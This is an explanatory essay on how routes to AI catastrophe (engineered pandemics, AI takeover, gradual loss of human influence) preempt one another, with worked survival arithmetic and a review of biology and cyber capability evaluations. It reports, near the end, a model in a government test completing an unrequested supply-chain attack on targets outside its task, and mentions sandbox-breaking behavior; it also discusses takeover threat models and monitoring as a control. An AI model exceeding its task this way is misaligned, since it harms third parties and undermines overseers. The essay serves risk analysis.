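# Preemption and timing among routes to AI catastrophe

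## What it means for one AI catastrophe to come first

Advanced AI could lead to catastrophe by several routes, or distinct causal paths. A small group might use AI to design a pandemic. AI systems might take power from the people who run them, or a few people might use such systems to take power from everyone else. Humans might also gradually lose influence over events. A route is live once the capabilities, access and motives it needs are in place and defences would not reliably stop it. If routes go live at different times, one may produce a catastrophe before the others can. That route then preempts the others, in the sense used in the philosophy of causation.

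In a hypothetical case with two routes to catastrophe, AI systems become good enough at biology in year 2 to help a small group make and release a disease that would end civilization, and a group that wants to do so exists. Without the pandemic, AI systems would become able to take over the world in year 8, and their developers would still have no way to prevent it. If nobody intervenes, the pandemic happens in year 2 and the takeover never happens, because the engineers, data centres and power stations it depended on are gone.

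Now suppose governments make every company that sells synthetic DNA check its orders, and this stops the group permanently. Billions of people who would otherwise have died live through years 2 to 8, and they have six years to work on the takeover problem. But the checks don't affect the AI systems of year 8. If nobody uses the six years well, there is still a catastrophe, later and of a different kind.

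The governments in this story have closed a route, so the pandemic can no longer happen, but the takeover is still due in year 8. Slowing AI development as a whole would have delayed all routes, moving year 2 and year 8 back together. The deferral is the six years between the averted catastrophe and the later one. Final survival means getting past every route, not only the pandemic. How much closing one route raises the chance of final survival depends on how likely the remaining routes are to lead to catastrophe.

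### Any one of them is enough

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that widely available AI "hackers and virologists" would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. These catastrophes include engineered pandemics, in which AI supplies expertise the attackers lack, and cyberattacks on the systems a society depends on. They also expect AI to upset the balance of power between states, making a great-power war more likely. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain enough power to act against human wishes and nobody can stop them, whereas a seizure of power by people leaves a human ruler in charge. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview with Andy Fitch, calls the general outcome "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime holds global power and humanity may never escape.

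Kaj Sotala sketches one version of the slow route in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, a summary of his 2018 book chapter. Companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another to AI systems, until those systems make all the decisions. People know this is risky, but the systems are profitable and pleasant to have, and by then people have built too much around them to give them up.

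Sotala's main claim is that the risks are disjunctive, meaning that "A or B or C could happen" and any one of them could be disastrous. He was reacting to a habit of discussing AI risk through a single story, in which a research group builds an AI with general intelligence, and the AI becomes vastly more capable than any human, escapes, and takes over. Critics could fairly object that this story needs many details to all come true. Sotala accepts that objection but argues that the risk remains, since an AI might reach a dangerous position in other ways. For example, it might never have to escape, because its owners release it to make money, or keep it officially confined but always follow its advice.

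*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, explains how a disaster's probability depends on the way its conditions combine. In a conjunctive model, the disaster needs several conditions at once, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. In a disjunctive model, any one of the conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable of them. If a pandemic has a 20% chance and a takeover 30%, the chance that at least one would happen is between 30% and 50%, depending on how often the two would occur together. Both models can apply at once, because each route to catastrophe needs capabilities, access and motives, but any one route is enough.

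Sotala's table of alternatives would yield dozens of routes to catastrophe, since it combines different sources of capability, different ways of gaining autonomy and different numbers of AIs. A coarser division is enough for questions about timing. Two scenarios are worth treating as separate routes if someone could block one and leave the other open.

"Any one is enough" also needs a qualification, because some catastrophes are not final. One route preempts another only if it destroys the other's opportunity, and only a very complete catastrophe does that. Sotala distinguishes an AI that could dominate the world completely from one that could only do catastrophic damage, which he defines as ten million or more deaths. A disaster of that size would be among the worst in history, but society and its data centres would survive, so another AI catastrophe could still follow. Sotala suggests that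 the resulting turbulence would weaken institutions and long-term planning, which could contribute to another AI project failing even more badly.

The routes can also affect each other. Sotala (2016) points out in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that an AI that had gained power gradually might also find a way to make itself far more powerful, turning a slow route into a fast one. One route's date can also depend on another's. Sotala imagines two AIs, each able to take over if it prepares for long enough. The longer either one waits, the likelier it is that the other moves first, so each has reason to act early even if its odds of success are poor. By the same reasoning, disabling one AI would give the other a reason to wait. Assuming that closing one route leaves every other date unchanged is therefore a simplification, which works well for checks on DNA orders but badly for two AIs watching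 each other.

### Two assassins

The idea of preemption comes from a problem in defining causes. David Lewis's *Causation* (1973) starts from the idea that a cause makes a difference: one event depends causally on another if it would not have occurred without the other. This test fails when a backup cause would have produced the same effect anyway.

*Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives the standard example of preemption. Two assassins, A and B, agree that one of them will shoot a dictator, and both take aim. A fires first, and B, seeing A pull the trigger, holds fire. A's shot kills the dictator, but the death does not depend on A, because B would have fired if A had done nothing. A's act is a preempting cause and B's is a preempted one, which *Causation as Influence* (Lewis, 2004) calls a backup.

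If instead several assassins shoot at the same moment and each bullet is enough to kill, no one preempts anyone. Philosophers call this symmetrical overdetermination. In a broader sense, "overdetermination" also covers the backup case, because the outcome has more than one sufficient cause and removing one of them does not prevent it. But the two cases differ in timing, which matters a good deal here. Removing one of the simultaneous shooters doesn't change when the dictator dies, while removing A lets him live until B shoots. In the pandemic story, the corresponding delay is six years.

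Preemption can happen early or late. In early preemption, one cause cuts off a backup cause near its beginning. In late preemption, the backup is already under way when the first cause produces the outcome. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it before Billy's arrives. A pandemic in year 2 that ends AI development before anyone builds the systems that would have taken over is a case of early preemption. If the pandemic struck in year 8, with a takeover already under way, it would be a case of late preemption, and preventing the pandemic would delay catastrophe only slightly.

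In all of these examples, B never misses. A later route to AI catastrophe is usually a less certain backup, so an example from Lewis fits it better. Two terrorists put unreliable bombs on planes, one on Flight 13 and the other on Flight 17. Only the bomb on Flight 13 goes off, and a newspaper prints the headline "Airline bomb disaster". The bomb on Flight 17 raised the probability of that headline but did not cause it. Similarly, if the takeover has a 30% chance of succeeding, someone who stops the pandemic does much more than delay a catastrophe that was bound to happen.

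### "It would have happened anyway"

Suppose, though, that the takeover really is certain. A catastrophe of some kind would then have happened even without the pandemic, but it would have happened later.

Lewis considers the same argument about death. The Australian outlaw Ned Kelly was hanged, but he was mortal and would have died eventually anyway. If that meant the hanging didn't cause his death, nothing would ever cause anyone's death. Lewis answers that Kelly would have died a different death. His 1973 paper uses the example of Socrates. If Socrates had fled Athens and a lion had eaten him, that event would have fitted the words "the death of Socrates", but it would not have been the death he actually died. "AI catastrophe" is also a description that different events can fit, including the pandemic and the takeover. The governments that check DNA orders prevent the pandemic for good,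 but an AI catastrophe could still happen later.

Not every delay produces a new event. Lewis once postponed a seminar talk from October to December instead of cancelling it, because he wanted that very talk to take place. He thinks there is no fixed answer to how much delay turns one event into another, so he asks when and how something happens as well as whether it does. In what he calls when-on-whether dependence, the time of one event depends on whether another occurs. If the takeover is certain, the DNA checks affect when and how a catastrophe happens, but not whether one does.

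The pandemic would have prevented the takeover, so whoever prevents the pandemic lets the takeover happen and might, awkwardly, count as a cause of it. Lewis was willing to count something that delays an event as one of its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia counters with an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in which December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. According to Bennett, the common-sense view is that the rain caused the delay but not the fire. That seems right about how people use the word "cause". But both sides agree about what happened to the forest and in which month. Someone deciding whether to stop a pandemic needs facts of that kind, and blame for the takeover is a separate question.

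### Three dates for every route

Each route has three dates, rather than the single date used so far: when the route becomes live, when its point of no return passes, and when the harm is complete. The point of no return is the moment after which nobody can avert the catastrophe.

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that planning should focus on the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He thinks this could happen years before any AI is visibly in charge. He quotes Ord making the same point about climate change, whose effects lag so far behind their causes that Ord focuses on the "time of action".

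An invented timeline shows how far apart the dates can be. It adds a slow loss of human influence to the two earlier routes, and in it nobody attempts the pandemic until four years after it becomes possible. Each row gives a route's dates as if the other routes did not exist.

| Route | Becomes live | Point of no return | Harm complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | Year 2 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
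| Slow loss of human influence | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 25 |
| Takeover by AI systems | Year 8 | Year 9 | Year 10 |

Which route comes first depends on which date is compared. The pandemic is the first to become live and the first to complete its harm. The slow loss of influence is the first to pass its point of no return, though it finishes fifteen years after both of the others. A government that foils the pandemic in year 6 still saves billions of lives, but it does not save human control of the future, because the loss of control had already become irreversible in year 5, when very little would have looked wrong.

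The three dates need not come in that order. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, so it lacks the access that a live route needs. But nobody knows how to give it safe goals, other developers will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them not to, so the point of no return has passed before the route is live. In another example, the use of AI that is weak at everything except persuasion has made politics so tribal that no government or AI project will take the danger seriously. The systems that eventually do the damage may not exist yet.

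Kokotajlo concedes that influence might not vanish on one day, and that a gradual loss may already have begun. This concession matters more than he suggests, because a gradual loss has no point of no return until someone picks a threshold. Suppose human influence shrinks by 30% a year from the start of year 3. Half of it is gone after two years, which matches the year 5 in the table. Losing nine tenths takes about six and a half years, until partway through year 9. With that threshold, the slow route locks in after the takeover instead of before the pandemic. Two people could therefore agree on every fact in this timeline but disagree about which danger comes first because they chose different thresholds.

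### Risks that build up and risks of crossing over

The remaining distinction is between state risks and transition risks, also called step risks. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set it out in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in some condition, and it builds up the longer that condition lasts. For example, if nothing deflects asteroids, one is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk comes from moving into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. In his interview with Ord, Fitch sums up the implication by saying that people should deal with state risks as fast as possible and manage transition risks as sustainably as possible.

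In the two-route story, the pandemic behaves like a state risk if the DNA checks are good but imperfect. With a 1% chance each year that some group gets past them, the total risk is about 6% over six years and about 11% over twelve. The takeover looks more like a step risk, which humanity runs once, when it first builds systems able to overpower it. The forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. It also links state risks with nature and step risks with human activity, but the pandemic is an exception because it is human-made and its total risk grows with every year of exposure.

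According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. He was judging a world without AI systems that can help make pandemics, so his judgement does not apply to years 2 to 8 of the story. In those years such systems exist, takeover is not yet possible, and each year of waiting carries a chance of catastrophe from other causes (the background hazard).

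Takeover may not stay a pure transition risk either. If people keep using AI systems that could overpower them, and stay safe only by monitoring those systems closely, they face the risk every year that the monitoring is needed, including after year 8.

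## What blocking the first route changes

Route A is the pandemic in year 2, and route B is the takeover in year 8. Their probabilities here are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose first that each route is certain to end in catastrophe unless someone closes it. Closing A alone then delays catastrophe by six years, as before. Closing B alone has no effect, because the pandemic still comes in year 2 and would have prevented the takeover anyway. Closing both prevents catastrophe.

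The value of each piece of work therefore depends on whether the other gets done. Closing only A gains six years, closing only B gains nothing, and closing both prevents extinction. If a team starts work on the takeover problem in year 1 and its research succeeds completely, it still achieves nothing unless another team stops the pandemic.

Demographers have a milder version of the problem, since a person saved from one disease can still die of another. Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make if Cancer Were Eradicated?*, pointed out that a cure would at first reduce deaths by the number of people now dying of cancer. But more people would soon die of other things, so in the long run the cure would make fairly little difference. *Disease Prevention*, a study of how eliminating various diseases would affect lifespans and health costs, estimates that without cancers and other tumours,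 men's life expectancy at birth would rise by about four years, from 78.5 to 82.6.

The comparison breaks down in one respect. Everybody dies eventually, whereas a civilization might get past every route.

### When neither route is certain

Suppose A has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe in year 2, and B has a 60% chance in any world that reaches year 8. Out of 100 such worlds, A ends 30 in year 2, B ends 42 of the remaining 70 in year 8, and 28 survive. The chance of surviving both is 28%, which is the 70% chance of getting past A multiplied by the 40% chance of getting past B.

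If someone closes A, all 100 worlds reach year 8, when B ends 60 of them and 40 survive. Closing A spares the 30 worlds it would have ended, but B ends 18 of those six years later, so final survival rises by only 12 percentage points.

Epidemiologists distinguish the same two outcomes when they study the effects of an exposure. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) separates an "accelerated onset", where the patient would otherwise have developed the disease later, from an "all-or-none" effect, where the patient would otherwise never have developed it. In these terms, the pandemic accelerates catastrophe in 18 worlds and has an all-or-none effect in 12. A government that stopped the pandemic would not learn until year 8 which kind of world it was in.

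Closing B instead leaves the 30 pandemics in place, but the other 70 worlds all survive. That is a gain of 42 points, compared with 12 for closing A.

This result doesn't depend on B coming last. If the takeover is instead due in year 2 and the pandemic in year 8, the takeover ends 60 worlds, the pandemic ends 12 of the remaining 40, and 28 survive, as before, because the order of multiplication doesn't change the product. Closing A still gives 40% survival, and closing B still gives 70%.

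The order determines which catastrophe happens and when. With the pandemic first, there are 30 pandemics and 42 takeovers. With the takeover first, there are 60 takeovers and 12 pandemics. Twice as many worlds are also gone by the end of year 2, which matters to anyone who hopes to be alive in year 5.

The order of the routes affects final survival only if time or effort can change the chance of B. Suppose six more years of research would cut the chance of B, a takeover, from 60% to 40%, and the chance of surviving A is 70%. If the takeover is due in year 8, the research can be done in time and the chance of final survival is 70% times 60%, or 42%. If it is due in year 2, there is no time for the research and the chance stays at 28%. So an argument that closing A is especially valuable because A comes first also needs a claim about how quickly further work makes B less dangerous.

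Closing A gains only 12 points because B is so dangerous. The gain is A's chance multiplied by the chance of getting past B. If A had a 3% chance and B a 6% chance, closing A would raise final survival by 2.8 points out of a possible 3, so B would barely reduce the gain. People who disagree about whether stopping the first catastrophe "only postpones things" may agree about this logic but disagree about how likely the later catastrophe is.

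The same multiplication applies when nobody can close a route completely. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how to divide a budget among several independent risks of extinction when the aim is to survive all of them. In their example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the first gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both (9% times 40%) and the second gives 3.2% (4% times 80%). The smaller increase helps more because it more than doubles the chance it applies to, while the larger increase only doubles the other.

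Their rule is to divide the present chance of surviving each risk by the improvement that a given sum of money would buy, and start with the risk that has the lowest ratio. The rule doesn't take dates into account. Suppose the chance of getting past A is 70%, the chance of getting past B is 40%, and a budget could add 20 points to either. Spending it all on A gives a 36% chance of getting past both (90% times 40%). An even split gives 40% (80% times 50%). Spending it all on B gives 42% (70% times 60%), which is the best available.

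Elga and colleagues then tested whether people follow it. Across two experiments, 2,072 participants each played the director of an organization with $100 million to divide among three risks. They were fairly good at favouring risks that money would reduce a lot, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Telling participants by what factor the full budget would multiply the chance of surviving each risk did not improve their choices.

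The participants were members of the American public recruited online, so policymakers might do better. The problems assumed that every dollar buys the same improvement, and they did not specify when the risks would occur. Elga and colleagues suggest that people may focus on more imminent risks regardless of their probability, which would draw attention towards A, but they did not test this.

### Closing one route and delaying both

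Closing A and slowing AI development both put off the year-2 catastrophe, but they affect the later route quite differently. The table compares the two for the same 100 worlds, assuming that extra time reduces neither risk.

| Action | A is due | B is due | Worlds ended by A | Worlds ended by B | Worlds that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 2 | Year 8 | 30 | 42 | 28 |
| Close A | Never | Year 8 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
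| Close B | Year 2 | Never | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Delay both by four years | Year 6 | Year 12 | 30 | 42 | 28 |

Closing A leaves B's date unchanged. In the 70 worlds that would have escaped the pandemic anyway, people working on the takeover problem still have until year 8. The other 30 worlds now reach year 8 too, with people alive to work on the problem.

A general delay gives everyone four more years before the takeover, including the people in those 70 worlds. But just as many worlds end unless people use the time to make A or B less likely. Closing A raises final survival even if nobody learns anything, as long as B isn't certain.

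Slowing ageing is comparable to delaying all routes. *Tragedy and delight*, an essay on the ethics of slowing ageing, reports that laboratory animals whose ageing has slowed are less likely to have cancer at any given age, but they still die of age-related diseases, and their lifetime risk of getting one changes little. *The decline of 'Deaths of Despair' in Italy* uses a standard method for estimating how many years people would gain if one cause of death disappeared. The method sets deaths from that cause to zero and leaves the other causes unchanged, as closing one route would.

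The two actions also distribute extra years differently. Delaying both routes gives four years to each of the 72 worlds that will end anyway. Closing A gives six years to only 18 such worlds, but it saves another 12 for good. Someone who cared mostly about the people alive now might prefer the delay, while someone who cared mostly about final survival would close A. (How much the years themselves are worth is a further question.)

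Few real policies would be purely one or the other. Suppose a government slowed AI development only after systems that could help someone cause a pandemic were already in circulation. The slowdown would come too late to delay A, so it would delay only B. The gap between the routes would grow, and people would be exposed for longer to any remaining pandemic risk.

### Critch's estimates for two routes

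Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, published estimates for two successive routes in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He puts the chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI at about 85%.

Of this, 35% is the chance that people lose control of one of the first few AGI systems in a way that leads to extinction. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match humans across most kinds of work.) The other 50% is the chance that humanity survives that stage but gradually cedes control of the Earth to AGI and dies out as a result. In this slower process, companies automate mining, construction, manufacturing and freight until machines can sustain an economy of their own. Industries that serve only humans, such as health care and farming, wither. The eventual deaths might come from pollution, resource depletion or war.

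Closing only the first route would lower the total risk of extinction from 85% to about 77%, if the rescued worlds faced the same later risk as the worlds that already escape that route. Out of 100 worlds, 65 escape early loss of control, and humanity later goes extinct in 50 of those, or about 77%. Critch does not give that figure, but it follows from the two he does give. Simply subtracting the first route's 35 points would leave a 50% risk, but that would be right only if none of the rescued worlds later ended in extinction. Closing only the second route would lower the total to 35%.

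The gain is small because his estimate for the second route is high. If he had put the additional risk at 10% instead of 50%, a world that escaped early loss of control would have had only a 15% chance of dying out later, and closing the first route would have cut the total from 45% to about 15%.

Critch also gives dates, and he separates the time when extinction becomes unavoidable from the time when people die.

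| Route | Total chance of extinction | When most of the risk falls | When the last people die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early loss of control | 35% | Before 2030 (28%) | Before 2040 |
| Industries ceasing to serve humans | 50% | 2030 to 2040 (40%) | 2040 to 2050 |

For the first route, he writes that AI developments before 2030 might "seal our fate", meaning that they guarantee extinction within a fairly short time. That point of no return is the deadline for closing the route. If the world passed it in 2029, people might still be going to work in 2035, and some might be campaigning to protect farming or health care from the machine economy. Even if the campaign succeeded, it would not prevent extinction.

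Blocking the first route would delay catastrophe by very roughly a decade, whether one measures by when it becomes unavoidable or by when people die. That would give people alive today substantially more years of life, even if extinction still followed.

All of these numbers are one person's judgement. Critch bases his forecast of when AGI will arrive on years of AI research and private forecasting practice, and he says he doesn't expect debate to change it. By contrast, he offers the 85% as a forecast he would like his readers to change. The estimates are most useful as a worked example of how two large risks combine, and somebody with different numbers can easily redo the division.

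### Which worlds get rescued

The step from 85% to 77% relied on the assumption that a takeover is as likely in worlds rescued from the first route as in worlds that escaped it unaided. It may well be more likely in the rescued worlds. A world about to suffer an AI-assisted pandemic probably has weak institutions, reckless companies or a government that ignores warnings, and any of these would also make a takeover more likely.

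To see how much this could matter, suppose that half of the 100 worlds in the example of A and B are careless and half are careful. Careless worlds have a 50% chance of ending through A and, if they get past it, a 90% chance of ending through B. For careful worlds, the chances are 10% and 30%. Averaged over all the worlds, the chances are still 30% for A and 60% for B.

| Type of world | Number | Ended by A | Ended by B | Survive | Survive if A is closed |
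|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 50 | 25 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Careful | 50 | 5 | 13.5 | 31.5 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 36 | 34 | 40 |

With A open, final survival is 34% instead of 28%, because the same careful worlds tend to get past both dangers. Closing A raises it to 40%, a gain of 6 points instead of 12. Of the 30 worlds that closing A rescues, 25 are careless, and B ends nearly all of those in year 8.

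Estimating the later risk from worlds that escaped the earlier one understates it here. With A open, 70 worlds reach year 8 and B ends 36 of them, or 51%. With A closed, B ends 60% of the worlds that reach year 8. Closing A puts no world in more danger, but the proportion rises because it now includes careless worlds that A would have ended. Someone who applied the 51% figure to all 100 worlds would expect 49 to survive once A was closed, when only 40 would.

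Something similar has happened in medicine. *The rise in the number of long-term survivors from different diseases* examined how better survival after five major diseases affected life expectancy in Sweden over two decades. More people were surviving breast and colon cancer, but the long-term survivors had higher mortality at older ages than the population as a whole. Once the study counted both the better survival and the growing number of survivors, each cancer's net contribution to life expectancy was slightly negative. The parallel is loose, because a disease or its treatment can cause lasting damage, so the survivors may not have been frailer to begin with. But a civilization that only just stopped a pandemic might still be damaged too in year 8.

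The writer Zvi Mowshowitz applies similar reasoning to AI in *Stages of Survival*, which considers worlds that deliberately stop before building any model capable of becoming AGI. People in such a world must have appreciated the danger and managed to coordinate, and coordination must have been fairly easy. Those advantages would also have helped if they had gone ahead, so worlds that stop are probably safer than average in other ways too. But Mowshowitz suggests that people there may have taken the danger seriously because making AI safe was visibly harder in their world. In that case, their caution at one stage would be a bad sign for the next.

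The rescued worlds could even be more likely than average to survive B. Suppose that half of the worlds spread AI widely, so that many small groups could misuse it but no single company or system gains a decisive advantage. These worlds have a 50% chance of ending through A and a 30% chance of ending through B. The other half keep AI in a few hands, which makes a pandemic less likely (10%) and a takeover more likely (90%). The averages are again 30% and 60%, but final survival is now only 22%, and closing A raises it to 40%, a gain of 18 points. The gain is this large because most of the worlds that the pandemic would have ended are in the first half, where the chance of getting past year 8 is 70% once A is closed.

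So with the same two averages, closing A can raise survival by 6, 12 or 18 points. In all three cases, closing A brings final survival to 40%, because every world then faces B and the average chance of B is 60%. The cases differ in how many worlds would have survived if A had stayed open.

Critch's estimates allow a similar range of outcomes. On his figures, 50 worlds in 100 die out through the second route whatever happens to the first. Closing the first route rescues another 35, but some of these may later die out too. The total risk would be between 50%, if none of them did, and 85%, if all of them did and closing the first route only delayed their extinction. The 77% figure is much closer to 85%, and the true figure is higher if people in the rescued worlds are more careless than those in the others.

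### How the route is closed

So far we have assumed that closing A leaves B's chance in each world unchanged, as if someone could prevent the pandemic and change nothing else. Real actions have side effects, and some of them affect B's chance.

Höfler discusses this problem with an example borrowed from the epidemiologist Sander Greenland. A lifelong heavy smoker dies of lung cancer at 54. How much longer he would have lived if he had not died of it depends on what prevented the death. If he had never smoked, his risk of heart disease and other cancers would have been lower too, and he might have lived for many more years. If chemotherapy had saved him, those other risks would have been unchanged, and he might not have lived much longer. Höfler concludes that researchers should evaluate the particular action that removes a cause of death, since removing the cause has no single effect.

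Checks on DNA orders resemble the chemotherapy because they stop the pandemic but do nothing about AI systems that might take over. Suppose AI companies instead stopped the pandemic by guarding their most capable models closely and watching how people and programs use them. This could also make it harder for an AI system to act unnoticed. If it cut B's chance from 60% to 45%, final survival would rise to 55%, compared with 40% from the DNA checks. More than half of the 27-point gain would come from the effect on B, much of it in worlds that would not have had a pandemic anyway.

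An action of this kind can raise final survival more than closing A would, even if it leaves A partly open. In the earlier example of careless and careful worlds, if a reform made every careless world careful, A would still have a 10% chance everywhere, but B's chance would be 30% everywhere, and final survival would be 63%. Closing A completely without making anyone more careful would give 40%.

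Critch's two routes show the same contrast. He says a good deal of current safety work aims to make AI systems obedient, which addresses much of the early loss-of-control risk. He argues it doesn't address the later risk, because some people are indifferent or opposed to human survival, and obedient systems would serve them as well as anyone else. Closing the first route through obedience would therefore be like the chemotherapy. He thinks the main thing that could reduce the first risk is regulation that allows many uses of AI but prohibits uncontrolled, fully automated AI research. Governments able to enforce such a rule might also be better placed to protect industries that serve humans. If that cut the later risk from 77% to 60%, the total would also fall to 60%.

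Closing A can also make B more likely. A government might stop the pandemic by taking sweeping surveillance powers and putting every advanced AI system under the control of a few officials. That could make those officials more likely to seize power later, which counts here as part of B. The chance of final survival is 28% with A open, so closing A helps only if B's chance stays below 72%. If the new powers raised B's chance from 60% to 75%, final survival would fall to 25%, even though the government had prevented the pandemic.

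## Which routes are becoming possible first

The dates used above, year 2 for the pandemic and year 8 for the takeover, were made up, and real dates are harder to find. Most of the public evidence consists of announcements that an AI model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its developer has promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, both have thresholds for biology, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

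A model reaching a capability threshold isn't enough to make a route to catastrophe possible. The developer may have declared the threshold reached as a precaution, because tests couldn't rule out the ability. Even if the model does have the ability, the route also requires other things.

### Biological misuse

In July 2025, OpenAI applied a precautionary label of this kind to a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and run programs. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, the label for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but conceded that it had no definitive evidence the model could do this.

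Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while CB-2 concerns new weapons. MCNAIR, an external reviewer of Anthropic's testing, describes a CB-2 model as one that would let a well-resourced team do without the extremely specialised experts it would otherwise need.

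In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) placed its newest models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, at CB-1 but below CB-2. The CB-1 label is again a precaution, since Anthropic wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes that threshold. Anthropic based its CB-2 judgment on weaknesses that expert testers found. Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on their abstracts, and made errors that people without expertise in the field didn't notice.

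The models may not be far below the CB-2 threshold. In June, Anthropic said its judgement on Mythos 5 was much less clear than its judgements on earlier models, and it thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic also updated the threshold at some point before its *Risk Report* of August 2026, so judgements from different months may not be based on the same threshold.

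In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again placed it below the CB-2 threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the test results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's classification but complains that the company hasn't made clear what score would change it.

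Tests like these mostly measure plans and answers, but making a virus also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps with that skill. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a laboratory to work through five tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. A random half could use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off. The other half had only the internet.

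In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. This was the trial's main measure, and nine successes were too few to estimate AI's effect precisely. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

Other measures leaned towards a modest benefit. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and more of them got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues estimated a gain of about 1.4 times across all the tasks, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

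So high scores on biology tests in 2025 did not mean that a beginner with a chatbot could do the work. The trial is weaker evidence about when this route becomes possible, because its models are now more than a year old and a small group planning a pandemic might include a trained biologist.

Some people with scientific training may already be trying to develop biological weapons with AI. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*. That wording leaves open whether the scientists wanted a weapon. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that for 11 months Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover exchanges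 between its models and its contractors.

### What forecasters make of the biology evidence

The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments. Most didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

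Taken at face value, that puts the yearly risk at 1.5%. A later survey by the same institute suggests a lower figure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of the novice trial before it came out. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, five times the true figure. The virologists were the least accurate, at 40%. The superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in general, were the most accurate.

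After learning the trial's result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. No such repeat had appeared by October 2026, so the best evidence about beginners concerns models that companies have since replaced several times.

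The experts in the first survey also thought that defences could remove most of the risk. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, but at 0.4% if the models were also protected against being tricked and the law required DNA orders and customers to be screened.

None of these forecasts gives a date for a pandemic bad enough to preempt a takeover. Such a pandemic would have to be far worse than one that kills 100,000 people.

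### Cyberattacks

Models have moved through the cyber thresholds faster. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, and in September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a High model removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

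Anthropic's top cyber tier is for models that can run operations completely on their own, develop new methods of attack and adapt to keep their foothold. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic doesn't think Mythos 5.2 can do this. But the two companies define their thresholds differently, so their assessments don't show whose model is better at hacking.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has published a more direct result. It ran a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters turned off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the task. These results are evidence about both ability and behaviour, but a simulation can't show how well a real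 company's staff would respond.

The same skills help defenders. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the 1,829 published vulnerabilities in an Anthropic benchmark. Mozilla engineers have used successive Claude models to find and fix flaws in Firefox, and one says each round has left fewer and subtler bugs. He also says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results, which suggests that many flaws had survived the earlier rounds.

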